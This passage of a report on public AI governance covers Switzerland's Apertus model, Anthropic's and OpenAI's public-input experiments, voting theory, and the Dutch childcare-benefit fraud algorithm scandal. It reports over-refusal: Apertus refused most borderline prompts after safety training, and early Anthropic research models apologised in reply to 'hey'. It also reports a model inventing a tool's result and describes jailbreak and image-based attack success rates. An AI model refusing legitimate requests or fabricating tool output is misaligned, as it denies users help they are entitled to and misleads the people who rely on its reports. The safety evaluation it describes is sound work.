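The Apertus team wrote the charter itself in August 2025, drawing on what it saw as Switzerland's constitutional values. Most of the 11 articles would suit almost any developer. Under these articles, the model should put accuracy above style, refuse harmful requests, protect personal information and leave ultimate control with humans.

The article on collective decisions is more political. It tells the model to favour consensus over "winner-take-all outcomes", to prefer local solutions and to encourage "steady, careful steps instead of abrupt or radical shifts". Swiss politics usually works this way, but not every Swiss voter wants it to; in 1989, more than a third voted to abolish the army.

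The team did consult the public, but only after drafting the articles. It showed them to 163 Swiss residents, of whom about 143 passed a basic attention check, and asked whether chatbots should follow each one. On average, 97.3 per cent of those with an opinion agreed, or 90.8 per cent when people who were neutral or unsure are included. The article that stops the model from giving licensed professional advice had the lowest support, at 92.6 per cent of those with an opinion.

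Hernández-Cano and colleagues take these results as evidence that the charter "captures shared Swiss values". The results show that few people object to the principles, but respondents had no alternative text to choose from and did not decide how the model should act when two principles conflict. People who were asked to rank the articles put sound reasoning and verified facts first. They ranked the article on collective decisions, the most distinctively Swiss, among the less important.

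The preamble promises that the charter will change through "participatory refinement", and the Swiss AI Initiative plans to invite other institutions and communities to take part. But the charter has no rules on who may propose a change, who must approve it or how often anyone will review the charter. In a May 2026 talk, *Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI*, Schlag (2026) still described the charter as "our current view" of how AI models should behave. Private companies have unpublished or self-written rules, and at least one has experimented with letting citizens write them, so public ownership has not given the Swiss public an unusual say in the rules.

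For the first Apertus, the team used Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, rather than Swiss people to judge how well answers followed the charter. Qwen rated answers to controversial questions from 1 to 9, and training then made highly rated answers more likely. The team checked the ratings on answers it had deliberately made worse. This tests whether Qwen rates good answers above poor ones, but not whether its ratings match what people in Zurich or Geneva would consider neutral.

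### The charter training that the larger model skipped

Apertus 1.5 learned its safety behaviour mainly in the last stages of training. The earlier stage, in which the model imitated example conversations, included only about 16,000 refusals among 3.7 million examples. The team then trained both models to prefer answers that another AI model rated highly for qualities such as helpfulness.

The final stage used the charter directly. Apertus answered prompts from a set of 8,354, most of them about safety and values, and a newer Qwen model suggested improvements to each answer based on the charter. The team then trained Apertus to answer as it would have if given those suggestions. This stage took two hours.

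The smaller model went through the charter stage before release, but the 70-billion-parameter model did not, because the stage had made it worse at mathematics in early trials. After the release, the team traced the problem to mismatched software settings between two training stages. With the settings corrected, the charter stage improved the larger model's adherence by only 2.4 per cent.

The omission may therefore have done little harm. On the team's measure of adherence to the charter, the larger model scored 72.2 without the final stage, and the smaller one scored 66.7 with it. Still, the team's most capable model lacked the stage that the team describes as the most direct source of safety behaviour, and nobody outside the project could require it. Outsiders know this only because the team disclosed it, which a private developer could have chosen not to do.

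### How Apertus compares on safety tests

Xu and colleagues compared Apertus 1.5 with its predecessor and three other open-weight models: OLMo 3 from the Allen Institute for AI, Qwen3.5 from Alibaba and Llama 3.3 from Meta. The table gives the results as percentages, with the first Apertus's results in brackets.

| Test | Apertus 1.5, 8B | Apertus 1.5, 70B | OLMo 3, 7B | Qwen3.5, 9B | Llama 3.3, 70B |
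|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that succeeded (lower is better) | 26.5 (35.2) | 29.1 (31.9) | 21.0 | 1.6 | 39.2 |
| Toxic text in several languages (lower is better) | 7.9 (4.7) | 7.0 (3.7) | 7.0 | 3.9 | 6.3 |
| Score on a test of social bias (higher is better) | 67.6 (65.2) | 80.5 (68.6) | 73.2 | 75.3 | 72.0 |
| Correct answers about hazardous subjects (no preferred direction) | 53.5 (51.4) | 56.7 (54.9) | 49.8 | 45.8 | 57.1 |

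Apertus ranks in the middle of the group on how well it handles harmful requests, ahead of Llama but far behind Qwen. Testers got harmful help from the smaller Apertus model only 1.3 per cent of the time when they asked directly, but 31.5 per cent of the time when they used prompts that people had written to trick AI models. Toxic text in several languages became more common in version 1.5, though it remained fairly rare.

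The new ability to read images brought another weakness. In one test, harmful requests that included pictures succeeded 38 per cent of the time against the smaller model and 28.5 per cent against the larger one. Three of the four models that Xu and colleagues cite for comparison did better, at 18 to 25 per cent. The fourth, a European model called EuroVLM, did worse, at 52 per cent.

Safety training also made Apertus refuse many harmless requests. On a set of difficult borderline prompts, the smaller model's refusal rate rose from 3.6 per cent before the later stages of training to 81.5 per cent after them, and the larger model's rose from 2.9 to 67.6 per cent. Some of those prompts deserve a refusal, so the figures exaggerate the problem. But a public service also fails when it turns away a resident with a legitimate question. Xu and colleagues list unnecessary refusals among the model's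 limitations.

### Tests that could block the release

After the benchmark tests, the safety team tested the candidate models for Apertus 1.5 by hand, and a single risk that was both likely and severe could have blocked their release. The team checked whether the models would help with weapons, cyberattacks, disinformation or child sexual abuse, give dangerous health advice, or make false claims about private individuals. It also tested copies of the models without their safeguards, because people who download the weights can remove those safeguards.

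The evaluators cleared both models. They concluded that the models gave would-be makers of chemical weapons or explosives nothing beyond what they could find on the web, and no useful help with military tactics. The evaluators have not published the exact criteria, which could help attackers, but will provide the evaluation report on request.

Apertus gave warnings about harmful health advice in English, German, French and Italian, but not consistently in Serbian. The safety team ran each test in all five languages, and chose Serbian because many people in Switzerland speak it and the model had been trained on less of it. The team decided that this weakness should not block the release, because Apertus was still better than other widely used open models. That standard is reasonable for a developer comparing products, but less reassuring to a Serbian-speaking resident of Switzerland, who had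 no part in the decision and whose taxes helped pay for the model.

Three outside organisations had early access to the models. The security company Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland tested whether they could help hackers. The Cyber-Defence Campus, part of the Swiss defence ministry, assessed their overall risk, and Spiez Laboratory, also part of the ministry, examined chemical, biological and nuclear dangers. The ministry has specialists whom a university would struggle to hire, and it did not build the models it examined, unlike the inspectors at the American nuclear weapons plants before 1988.

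However, the outside evaluators, like the American nuclear safety board, could give advice but could not stop the release. Orange Cyberdefense reported that the models were of limited use to attackers, and the Apertus team then judged that these findings were not serious enough to block the release.

The team ran out of time to include a test on unhealthy relationships between people and chatbots. It only partly covered suicide and self-harm, and did not specifically test financial, legal or electoral advice. The lack of a specific test for electoral advice is a notable gap, because people in a direct democracy might consult the model before voting.

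### Inspection without control

Outsiders can learn more about Apertus than about almost any other model of its size. Researchers can examine intermediate versions to find when in training an unsafe behaviour first appeared. A month before the release of version 1.5, engineers from 15 organisations tried out the models, and one company, OnPrem.ai, found that the larger one sometimes invented the result of a software tool it was supposed to use. The Apertus team fixed the fault before the release.

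None of this gives Swiss voters a say in whether the team releases a model. By collecting 100,000 signatures within 18 months, they could force a national vote on a constitutional amendment to restrict public AI. But the team released Apertus 1.5 less than 11 months after the first version, so several newer models could be in use before anyone voted.

Openness instead lets people leave the official model and make their own version. Xu and colleagues write that anyone who disagrees with a principle in the charter "can see what to change, and retrain". A canton or university could do that, which makes Boucher's "theoretical power to modify" a public system more real than it would be with a closed model. An ordinary resident would need engineers and expensive computers, and would end up with a private copy while the official model stayed the same.

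The same freedom means that the team cannot undo a mistake. People had downloaded Apertus more than four million times by September 2026, according to *Swiss AI model Apertus one year on* (Ibrahim, 2026). One organisation may download a model many times, so this figure is not a count of users, but there are certainly many copies. If researchers found that the model had a dangerous ability, the universities could take down the official files and warn the people who had registered to download them, but they could not delete the copies or make anyone install a safer version. Any owner, public or private, would lose the power to stop a model by releasing it this way.

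### Who answers when someone else runs the model

Most people who use Apertus reach it through an organisation that did not build it. The Public AI Inference Utility, for example, offers it free on a website billed as a public library for AI. Metagov, a nonprofit research lab that began as a collaboration between centres at Harvard and MIT, runs the service with grants from Mozilla, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Cultural Innovation. CSCS, Amazon and several governments' computing programmes have donated the computers. The utility may eventually carry advertisements, something Schneier and Sanders hoped public ownership would make unnecessary. A separate Swiss cooperative plans to work with the Apertus team more permanently.

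Suppose a health insurer builds a chatbot on Apertus, and a customer falls ill after following its advice. The customer would probably sue the insurer, which chose the model and offered it to customers. The insurer would have difficulty recovering any damages from the universities, because the licence disclaims liability as far as the law allows and users must also accept a usage policy. Swiss law lets people claim compensation from the state for harm that its officials unlawfully cause, but the customer would have to show that publishing the model was unlawful and that it caused the illness, even though the insurer had adapted and deployed it.

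A public body that uses Apertus is easier to hold responsible. The canton of Ticino uses it to translate sensitive government documents, and would have to answer for a harmful error whether a person or the model made it. The hardest user to hold responsible is an anonymous operator abroad who has removed the safeguards. Someone harmed by that operator might find nobody to sue except the universities that built the model, which could reply that they had forbidden such use.

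Users may not know who made the model, because Apertus 1.5 sometimes names another company as its creator, especially in less common languages. The team has not worked out why. The universities are careful about their legal position. Schlag said in his May talk that the first model satisfied the relevant provisions of the European Union's AI Act, but the technical report for version 1.5 makes "no claim" about whether its published documents are legally sufficient.

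### Use and weaknesses after one year

Apertus has attracted users who need control over their data more than they need the best answers. Besides the translators in Ticino, they include Bajour, a news website in Basel, which runs the model in its newsroom to prepare a daily briefing and search years of transcripts from the cantonal parliament. EPFL researchers have based medical models on it. Current AI, an international partnership that is raising $2.5 billion for public alternatives to commercial AI, used it to build a prototype chatbot, according to EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot*.

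Ibrahim nevertheless found that weaknesses on key tasks limited the model's ability to compete. Sanders and Schneier judged the first version roughly equal to GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT of 2022. That version of Apertus scored about 70 per cent on a common test of general knowledge, while OpenAI's GPT-5 scored more than 92 per cent in 2025. The larger Apertus 1.5 model reaches 77 per cent in the team's own testing.

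Factual accuracy remains a serious problem. On short questions about real people and things, the smaller Apertus 1.5 model gave false answers 71.5 per cent of the time and the larger one 59.6 per cent, up from 54 per cent for its predecessor. Both models became much better at answering that they did not recognise things the testers had made up. Xu and colleagues warn that version 1.5 is not designed to carry out long tasks on its own as an agent, which is how many people now use commercial models. Schlag says the project is not trying to compete with the leading companies.

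### Why Swiss residents would share their data

Training Apertus on real conversations could improve it, and many Swiss residents seem willing to provide them. For *Trust by Context, Not by Design*, Wildemann and Ambach (2026) built a chatbot on the first 70-billion-parameter Apertus model to answer questions about upcoming national votes. They then asked 205 residents to donate their anonymised conversations to train an open-source model. Such conversations can reveal political opinions, which Swiss data protection law specially protects.

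Wildemann and Ambach tested whether openness and control would make people more willing to donate their data. Some participants saw a label, modelled on food labels, that summarised where the data would go and what safeguards applied. Some could limit how researchers used their data and how long researchers kept it. Others had both or neither. Neither the label nor the controls made a significant difference, but about 92 per cent of participants donated, which left little room for either to raise the rate.

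The participants' reasons were mostly public-spirited, such as improving AI, supporting democracy or helping research. This gives a public project an advantage that a company might find hard to buy. However, people who volunteer to discuss politics with a chatbot in a study are probably more willing to share than other people.

But the result also suggests that trust does little to keep an institution careful. People donated just as readily when they were told less and had less control, so the team could drop the safeguards without losing many donors. Those who did have controls used them to restrict how their data was used, even though they would probably have donated without them. Their willingness to donate therefore didn't mean they accepted every use of their data.

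### What would change with a more dangerous model

Xu and colleagues write that the main defence against misuse of Apertus is "capability limitations, rather than alignment", meaning that people can get past its safeguards, but the model is too weak to help them much. A public laboratory at the frontier could not rely on its model being weak. It also could not use the standard of being no worse than other open models, because the most capable model has no equal to compare it with.

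The tests would also have to change for a more capable model. The safety team assumed an attacker working at home, so it did not test for help with making biological or nuclear weapons, which requires special equipment or materials. The team accepts that such tests are important for frontier models but does not consider them a priority for a medium-sized one. A more capable model might help a well-equipped group make these weapons, and evaluators would need far more than a month or two of early access to find out.

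Any laboratory could adopt other parts of the Swiss approach. It could publish its charter, admit which training stages it had skipped, test in minority languages and let specialists from another ministry examine a model before its release. None of these steps requires open weights or depends on the model being weak.

The team may itself face this problem soon. Schlag's plans for Apertus 2.0 include a model up to ten times as large as the first, to narrow the gap with the leading open models. If a future version could give attackers real help, the team could not undo its publication, but keeping it secret would prevent the outside inspection that now makes up for the lack of formal oversight. The universities would then need an independent body that could see the unpublished tests and forbid a release.

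## Experiments in letting citizens write an AI model's rules

Swiss public bodies own Apertus, but the Swiss public did not write its charter. Anthropic and OpenAI, two private American companies, own their models but have asked members of the public how those models should behave. Their experiments test whether the public can control a model's rules without owning the model.

### A constitution from a thousand Americans

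Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with Constitutional AI, a method in which the developer writes a list of principles called a constitution. During training, the model produces pairs of answers to many prompts, a second model picks the answer that better fits a principle, and the training rewards answers of that kind. Anthropic's employees had written the constitution Claude used in 2023. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, published that October, acknowledged that this gave developers an "outsized role" in choosing the model's values.

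To find out what the public would write instead, Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that studies collective decisions about technology. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how they recruited 1,002 adults who roughly matched the American population in age, gender, income and region. Their survey company could not balance the sample by race. The researchers admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because less informed people in trial runs had submitted confused or irrelevant statements.

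The participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add new ones. They could agree, disagree or pass on a statement such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things", and generally had to cast 30 votes before proposing their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The Collective Intelligence Project removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and requests that training could not fulfil, which left 275.

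Huang and colleagues used software to sort participants into two groups according to how they voted. For each statement, they estimated the share of each group that agreed and multiplied the two shares. Simple majority voting would have let the larger group decide everything. Under their method, a statement backed by 95 per cent of the larger group but only 40 per cent of the smaller one would score 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38. That is below the cut-off of about 0.72, so the statement would fail even though roughly three-quarters of all participants supported it.

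The statements that failed to win over both groups included one that the AI should put the common good above individual preferences and an opposing one that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare.

The cut-off had no democratic basis. Huang and colleagues set it so that the public's constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's, because they feared that a very different document might disrupt the training. They then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

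### How the public's model differed from the company's

Anthropic trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions, one of which came from the public. About half the ideas in the two documents overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people, and it more often described behaviour to encourage than behaviour to avoid.

The model trained on the public's rules did about as well as the company's version on tests of knowledge and mathematics. It answered 72.3 per cent of questions correctly on a broad test of knowledge, against 72.4 per cent, and 85.6 against 85.2 per cent on school mathematics. It was less biased on all nine social dimensions of a standard test, including disability and physical appearance, although Anthropic described the difference as small. People who chatted with both models found them about equally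 helpful but slightly preferred the company's version on harmlessness, by a margin equivalent to winning about 53 per cent of direct comparisons.

On opinion-survey questions, the public's model matched the views of Americans of every political persuasion slightly less closely than the company's model did. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion, in keeping with the public's wish for impartiality. It was more forthcoming on questions of fact. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the company's model refused to answer.

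These results show that changing the rules changed the models' behaviour, but nobody had a way to directly measure how faithfully either model followed its rules. Anthropic also used the same training prompts for both models, which it later called a likely mistake because some of the public's principles were irrelevant to those prompts.

The engineers made other choices that mattered as much as the rules. Early versions of both models were so overcautious that one answered "hey" by apologising for its previous responses. The team fixed this by giving the harmlessness data less weight in training, a decision participants did not vote on. The team also doubted it could have trained the models without close help from the people who invented the method. A city that collected rules from its residents might therefore still depend on a company to apply them.

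In the instructions on Polis, participants were told that their rules would "directly instruct our AI chatbot's behavior" and that the AI would be widely used. But the model trained on their rules was a research model, and Claude kept its staff-written constitution. Anthropic did add one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. Anthropic calls its more recent constitution the "final authority" on how Claude should behave, and says publishing it lets people give useful feedback.

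### OpenAI's consultation on its Model Spec

OpenAI asked people about its existing rules rather than having them write new ones. Its Model Spec is a long public document that describes how its models should behave and whose instructions they should follow when instructions conflict. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a consultation with about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants had to read English but could write in their own languages.

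Each participant saw 5 to 20 prompts on which reasonable people might disagree, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking. Participants did not comment on the Model Spec itself. OpenAI then had its GPT-5 Thinking model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. The model and the participants agreed about 80 per cent of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

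The 80 per cent figure may overstate how closely the Model Spec matches people's preferences. OpenAI acknowledges that its ranking model had already learned from data about human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the rules. Where a rule was vague, the model could have relied on what people tend to like.

OpenAI's researchers and an automated system turned the disagreements into proposed amendments, and the company's internal reviewers decided which to accept. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad or unspecified audience. Despite substantial support for also allowing political content tailored to particular people, it refused because of the risk of individual targeting on a large scale. Participants also favoured allowing erotica for consenting adults, but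 OpenAI postponed this change until it had done more research and product work.

OpenAI's refusal on political content was probably sensible. A participant who sees one persuasive message has little reason to think about what would happen if a campaign sent a different one to every voter. OpenAI makes the same point about its method, which asked participants to react to single answers, not to make judgements about society. But the company never asked them whether the final amendments reflected their views, and nobody outside it could overrule its decision.

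That had not changed by March 2026. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that any employee may propose a change and that staff from several departments approve the final version. It calls consultations like the one in 2025 "public feedback mechanisms".

### When majority voting goes round in circles

Neither experiment settled what a model should do when two popular rules conflict. Participants on Polis approved or rejected each statement separately, so Huang and colleagues left the trade-offs to the model. Voting on which rules take priority would not always resolve this, because majority voting can fail to produce an answer even when each voter's preferences are consistent.

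Suppose three groups of equal size rank three rules for an AI assistant, to decide which should prevail in a conflict:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Protect privacy | Prevent harm | Obey the user |
| Group 2 | Prevent harm | Obey the user | Protect privacy |
| Group 3 | Obey the user | Protect privacy | Prevent harm |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer privacy to preventing harm, so privacy wins by two to one. Groups 1 and 2 prefer preventing harm to obedience, so preventing harm wins by the same margin. But groups 2 and 3 prefer obedience to privacy, so obedience beats privacy even though it lost to preventing harm, which lost to privacy. Each rule loses to one of the others, so no rule is the majority's favourite. The French mathematician Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

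A cycle gives power to whoever sets the order of the votes. If the first vote is between privacy and preventing harm, privacy wins, then loses to obedience in the second vote. If the first vote is between preventing harm and obedience, preventing harm wins, then loses to privacy. In this example, the rule left out of the first vote always wins. A company that sets the order could therefore choose the result even if citizens cast every vote and the count is accurate.

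### Voting rules for the whole of AI development

Social choice theory, the mathematical study of combining many people's preferences into one decision, offers ways to design better votes. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) apply it to AI in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*. They criticise Collective Constitutional AI for offering no formal guarantees and not using the theory's established results.

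Bachmann and colleagues describe an AI system as a function, f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) = Y, where X is a user's request, P₁ to Pₙ are the stated preferences of everyone with a stake in the system, and Y is the answer. This lets them define what it would mean for the system to respond to the public. Equal treatment is not enough, since a system that ignores everyone treats them all equally. The researchers suggest further conditions, including that stating a preference should never get somebody a worse answer than staying silent, and that the system should not give an answer if everyone prefers another one it could have given. No real system would always meet these conditions, but it would be possible to count how often one failed.

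Bachmann and colleagues treat choosing a constitution like electing a committee, with principles as the candidates. Suppose 60 per cent of voters support one set of ten principles, 40 per cent support a completely different set, and the constitution has room for ten. If the most popular principles win, the majority gets all ten. A proportional rule would give the majority six and the minority four. Multiplying the groups' support, as Huang and colleagues did, would give every principle a score of zero, because each has no support in one group. This method comes closer than proportional voting to giving a minority a veto. A proportional constitution might contain contradictory principles, however, and someone would still have to decide between them.

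Beyond a model's constitution, the proposal would have the public, or organisations representing it, help decide whether a system should exist, what data it should learn from, and what tests it must pass before release. For numerical limits, Bachmann and colleagues recommend methods based on the median, the middle value. If five groups proposed maximum failure rates of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 50 per cent, the median would be 3 per cent, while the average would be over 12. If the last group proposed 90 per cent instead, the median would still be 3 per cent.

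A binding limit of this kind would give the public a say in whether a company could release a model, which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offered. But Bachmann and colleagues have not tried the proposal on a real system, and they leave open who should count as having a stake. They also exclude the developer from voting because it ultimately decides what the function is. A developer could therefore hold a flawless vote and ignore the result, unless a law or contract prevented it.

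### Being consulted and having authority

In 1969 the American planning expert Sherry Arnstein proposed a ladder for judging how much power officials really give citizens. Its eight rungs run from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. Informing and consulting people are on the middle rungs, and Arnstein called them tokenism when nothing obliged officials to act on what they heard. Citizens begin to have real power at partnership, where officials must negotiate with them, and have more as they gain the authority to decide for themselves.

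Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues (2025), in *Participatory AI*, report that other researchers applied Arnstein's ladder to projects involving the public in AI and found that most only informed or consulted people. Participation also tends to come late, after developers have made the main technical decisions. Mushkani (2026), in *The urban right to AI*, takes up Arnstein's concern about tokenism and argues that city residents need actual power over AI systems that affect public space, and ways to contest what those systems do.

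Mushkani's own work in Montréal involved participants earlier than either company did. Over two years, 30 community organisations helped define what makes a public space inclusive, and their 634 concepts became six criteria for judging pictures of streets and squares. Participants compared pairs of pictures more than 37,000 times, and Mushkani used the comparisons to adjust an image generator. In 2,100 later judgements, residents preferred the adjusted model 700 times and the original 300 times, and had no clear preference in the other 1,100. Mushkani regards these neutral answers, which a developer might discard, as a reason for more discussion.

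OpenAI's exercise was consultation. Anthropic's is harder to classify. The votes largely determined the rules of the research model, which comes close to partnership, but for Claude, the product people use, the exercise was also consultation. Amsterdam's Participation Council, a public body, can likewise only advise the city on welfare policy, so consultation without authority is not unique to private companies.

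In a policy memo, Anthropic claimed that its method increases "representation, accountability, and transparency". The claim about transparency is fair, since the company published the votes, the code and its doubtful decisions. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* argues that a written constitution is also easier for the public to understand and debate than the unexplained choices of paid raters. But the method did not create accountability in Bovens's sense, because the participants dispersed after voting and had no power to recall the model, see its safety tests or compensate anyone it harmed.

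### Objections to the experiments, and the organisers' replies

A thousand people is a respectable sample of opinion within one country if the selection is sound, although the most common complaint is that a thousand cannot speak for millions. Anthropic's selection is more questionable than its sample size. Its screening questions favoured people who had both read about AI and discussed it recently. Huang and colleagues thought this would not bias the sample much, because 58 per cent of Americans had already heard of ChatGPT, but hearing of ChatGPT takes much less interest in AI. OpenAI's sample averaged fewer than 40 people in each country outside the United States. Both companies accept that their samples were too small to represent the world and present the exercises as first attempts.

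Critics can also object that the organisers set the agenda. Anthropic and its partner supplied 21 statements to start the discussion, seven of them inspired by the company's own constitution. Huang and colleagues reply that these probably made little difference among 275 statements, since only the earliest voters were especially likely to see them. Moderation may have mattered more. For example, the moderators removed a proposal to keep people with criminal records from using AI because it concerned access to the product, not the model's values. But that was a political proposal about who should have the technology, and the organisers kept the public from voting on it. OpenAI had even more control, because it selected every prompt and the answers that participants could rank.

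*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) warns that majorities could override minorities, and describes the process as a kind of majority rule. Huang and colleagues designed their scoring method to prevent this. It protects the smaller of the two voting groups, but gives much less protection to a minority spread across both. If disabled people made up 5 per cent of each group and all opposed a statement that everyone else supported, the statement would score 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, and pass easily. The participants happened to favour disabled people's interests, but the method did not guarantee that they would. The researchers could not say how particular minorities had voted, because they chose not to analyse the votes by demographic group, partly to protect privacy.

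The public also had no say on the most dangerous questions. Neither company asked people how reliably a model must refuse to help with a cyberattack, or whether to release a model that had failed a test. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not cover a company's governance, and worry that it could distract from efforts to improve it. OpenAI argues that some risks don't show up in individual answers and need expert judgement. It is also less willing to change the rules at the top of its hierarchy, which include its firmest safety limits.

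There is a good case for leaving technical tests to experts, since most people cannot judge whether a model's chemistry advice would help someone make a weapon. But expertise in chemistry does not settle how much risk to accept in return for a useful product. A company could ask a panel of citizens to set the limit on risk after hearing from experts, and commit by contract to withhold any model that exceeded it. The company would keep its shares and its engineers, but the citizens would have a power over its models that Swiss voters do not have over Apertus.

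## Two Dutch government systems for detecting benefit fraud

A government that owns an AI system can use it on its own citizens, who can't switch to another government. Two Dutch public bodies built models to flag benefit applications that might be wrong. The national tax authority ran its model for years without telling the public, and the wider scandal over its treatment of parents brought down the government in 2021. The city of Amsterdam disclosed how its model, Smart Check, worked, tried it on real applications for a few months in 2023, and then dropped it. Both models were publicly owned, so ownership can't explain why the two cases ended so differently.

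### What the childcare model scored

The Dutch state pays working parents part of their childcare costs in advance. The tax authority has run the scheme since 2005. In 2013 it introduced a "risk classification model", which estimated how likely each application was to contain an error of any kind, including an innocent one. An official then manually checked the high-scoring applications.

The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, explained in *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021) that a self-learning algorithm calculated the score from dozens of indicators, including the number of children in the family and whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials had added the citizenship indicator because of what they had found in earlier inspections. Foreign applicants who matched other indicators were more likely to be checked than Dutch applicants who matched the same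 ones. The finance minister later admitted that the tax authority had no proper, objective grounds for this.

The indicator counted people as foreign only if they had no Dutch nationality, so someone with both Dutch and Moroccan passports counted as Dutch. Separately, the tax authority kept second nationalities on file although it did not need them. Computable, a Dutch trade publication, reported that this affected 1.4 million people in May 2018. Staff also looked up applicants' nationalities, including second ones, when they suspected organised fraud. News reports often treated these practices as one.

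When a factor such as nationality influences who gets checked, a self-learning model can overestimate how strongly that factor predicts errors. Suppose one application in ten contains an error, whatever the applicant's nationality. If officials check 40 of every 100 foreign applicants and 20 of every 100 Dutch ones, they will find about four errors in the first group and two in the second. A model that treats unchecked applications as correct would estimate that foreign applicants make errors twice as often as Dutch ones.

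### What happened to a flagged family

According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the tax authority responded to a high score by suspending the family's benefit and asking the parents for more evidence that they were entitled to it. When parents asked what was missing or wrong, officials often did not answer. The official handling the case could not see why the model had given a high score, and the parents did not know that there was a model. The parents therefore could not argue that the score was wrong or that their nationality had raised it.

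The worst financial harm came from the law and how people applied it. The tax authority read the law to mean that parents who had failed to pay a small part of their own contribution lost the entire benefit. A family that had received €10,000 and left €200 of its own share unpaid could have to return all of it. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, accepted this reading until October 2019. Officials also labelled many parents as deliberate or grossly negligent offenders, which stopped them from repaying in affordable instalments. Families lost their homes, and some parents lost their jobs or their marriages.

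Amnesty International found that the tax authority also had to show that its fraud detection paid for itself, which gave officials a reason to recover as much money as possible, whether or not the accusations were true.

Officials came to suspect many victims without using the model. In the case that first exposed the scandal, they suspected a childminding agency in Eindhoven and stopped the benefits of hundreds of families who used it. Amnesty International calls the model a small but important part of the scandal. The model made foreign parents more likely to be checked, while the law and the officials determined how much an error would cost them. The tax authority removed the nationality indicator in October 2018, but for another year a parent with a small unpaid bill could still lose the entire benefit.

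### Seven years of inquiries

The usual chain of accountability, from officials through ministers to parliament, worked very slowly. In March 2017 the tax authority's own legal adviser, Sandra Palmen, warned that it had acted wrongly and should compensate the parents, but her superiors did not act. The national ombudsman criticised the Eindhoven case that August. Parliament did not see Palmen's memo until 2020.

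The newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL began reporting on the affair in 2018. Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept asking ministers for documents. Omtzigt belonged to a governing party, so his questions embarrassed his own side. The junior minister responsible for benefits, Menno Snel, resigned in December 2019.

A parliamentary committee questioned officials and ministers in public in late 2020. In its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, published on 17 December, the committee blamed the tax authority, the cabinet, parliament and the courts. Parliament had itself demanded tougher action on fraud and passed the law that ruined people. The government of Prime Minister Mark Rutte resigned on 15 January 2021.

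The resignation had limited consequences for those in charge. Rutte stayed on as caretaker prime minister, his party won the most seats in the election that March, and he led the next government. Prosecutors decided not to bring charges, partly because the Dutch state is immune from criminal prosecution for such acts. A second parliamentary inquiry, into three decades of anti-fraud policy, reported in February 2024.

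### The data protection authority's fines

The data protection authority received a tip about dual nationality in April 2017. It published its findings in July 2020 and decided on a fine of €2.75 million in November 2021. According to a government letter in Officiële Bekendmakingen, the state's official publications, the regulator raised two parts of the fine to the top of a higher band because the tax authority had discriminated.

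The regulator imposed a second fine, of €3.7 million, on 12 April 2022, according to the law firm Holla's *Tijdlijn 5 jaar AVG* (2023). The fine concerned a blacklist of people whom the tax authority suspected of fraud. The list held information on at least 244,273 people and 30,000 businesses, and staff consulted it when judging benefit applications and building risk models, according to the decision in Officiële Bekendmakingen.

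Nextens, a Dutch tax publisher, asked who would pay when one part of the government fined another. Taxpayers did, as they do when American regulators fine a public water company. The two fines totaled €6.45 million, which is very little for a national tax authority. The regulator's published findings probably mattered more, because they gave parliament and the parents an independent account of what had happened.

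The fines did not end the problems. In July 2025 the regulator found that another of the tax authority's risk tools, called RAM, had processed data unlawfully and distinguished between people by nationality without any known justification. It also found that the tax authority had avoided supervision for years by not reporting the tool (Officiële Bekendmakingen, 2025). The government accepted that officials should never have used RAM, but replied in Officiële Bekendmakingen that discriminatory processing does not prove that any particular taxpayer suffered. The tax authority has been under intensified supervision since mid-2024, according to the regulator's May 2026 letter, *BSN in betalingskenmerken en vorderingsnummers* (2026).

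### Compensation and the right to contest a score

In the winter of 2020–21, the government promised every recognised victim at least €30,000. Amnesty International objected that a flat sum ignored victims' individual losses and did not compensate them for the discrimination. Parents with larger losses can apply for more, but these claims have taken years. The government also cancelled many debts and added payments for the victims' children.

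About 70,000 parents had applied by the deadline at the end of 2023, and by 2025 the government had recognised more than 40,000 of them as victims. Paying 40,000 families only the minimum would cost €1.2 billion, nearly 190 times the two fines combined. Thousands of parents were still waiting in 2025 for a decision on their full losses, and the government hoped to finish most of the work by the end of 2027. Journalists often give a lower figure of nearly 35,000 parents wrongly accused of fraud. The government's count is higher partly because it includes people who suffered under the harsh rules without being accused of fraud.

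Compensation came through a special political scheme because objections and court appeals had failed parents. Judges applied the same strict reading of the law, and nobody could challenge a score they did not know existed. In 2025 the data protection authority set conditions for automated risk selection that address part of this problem. According to Officiële Bekendmakingen, someone must meaningfully review a selection before it can have serious consequences, and the person selected must be able to find out that they were selected.

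Another route is to challenge the whole system, which does not require each victim to prove why they were selected. Dutch civil society groups did this with SyRI, a government system that combined personal data to look for possible welfare fraud. In 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled that SyRI violated the right to private life (*Applied and Filtered*, 2026). But those groups knew SyRI existed, while parents did not know about the childcare model.

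### How Amsterdam designed Smart Check

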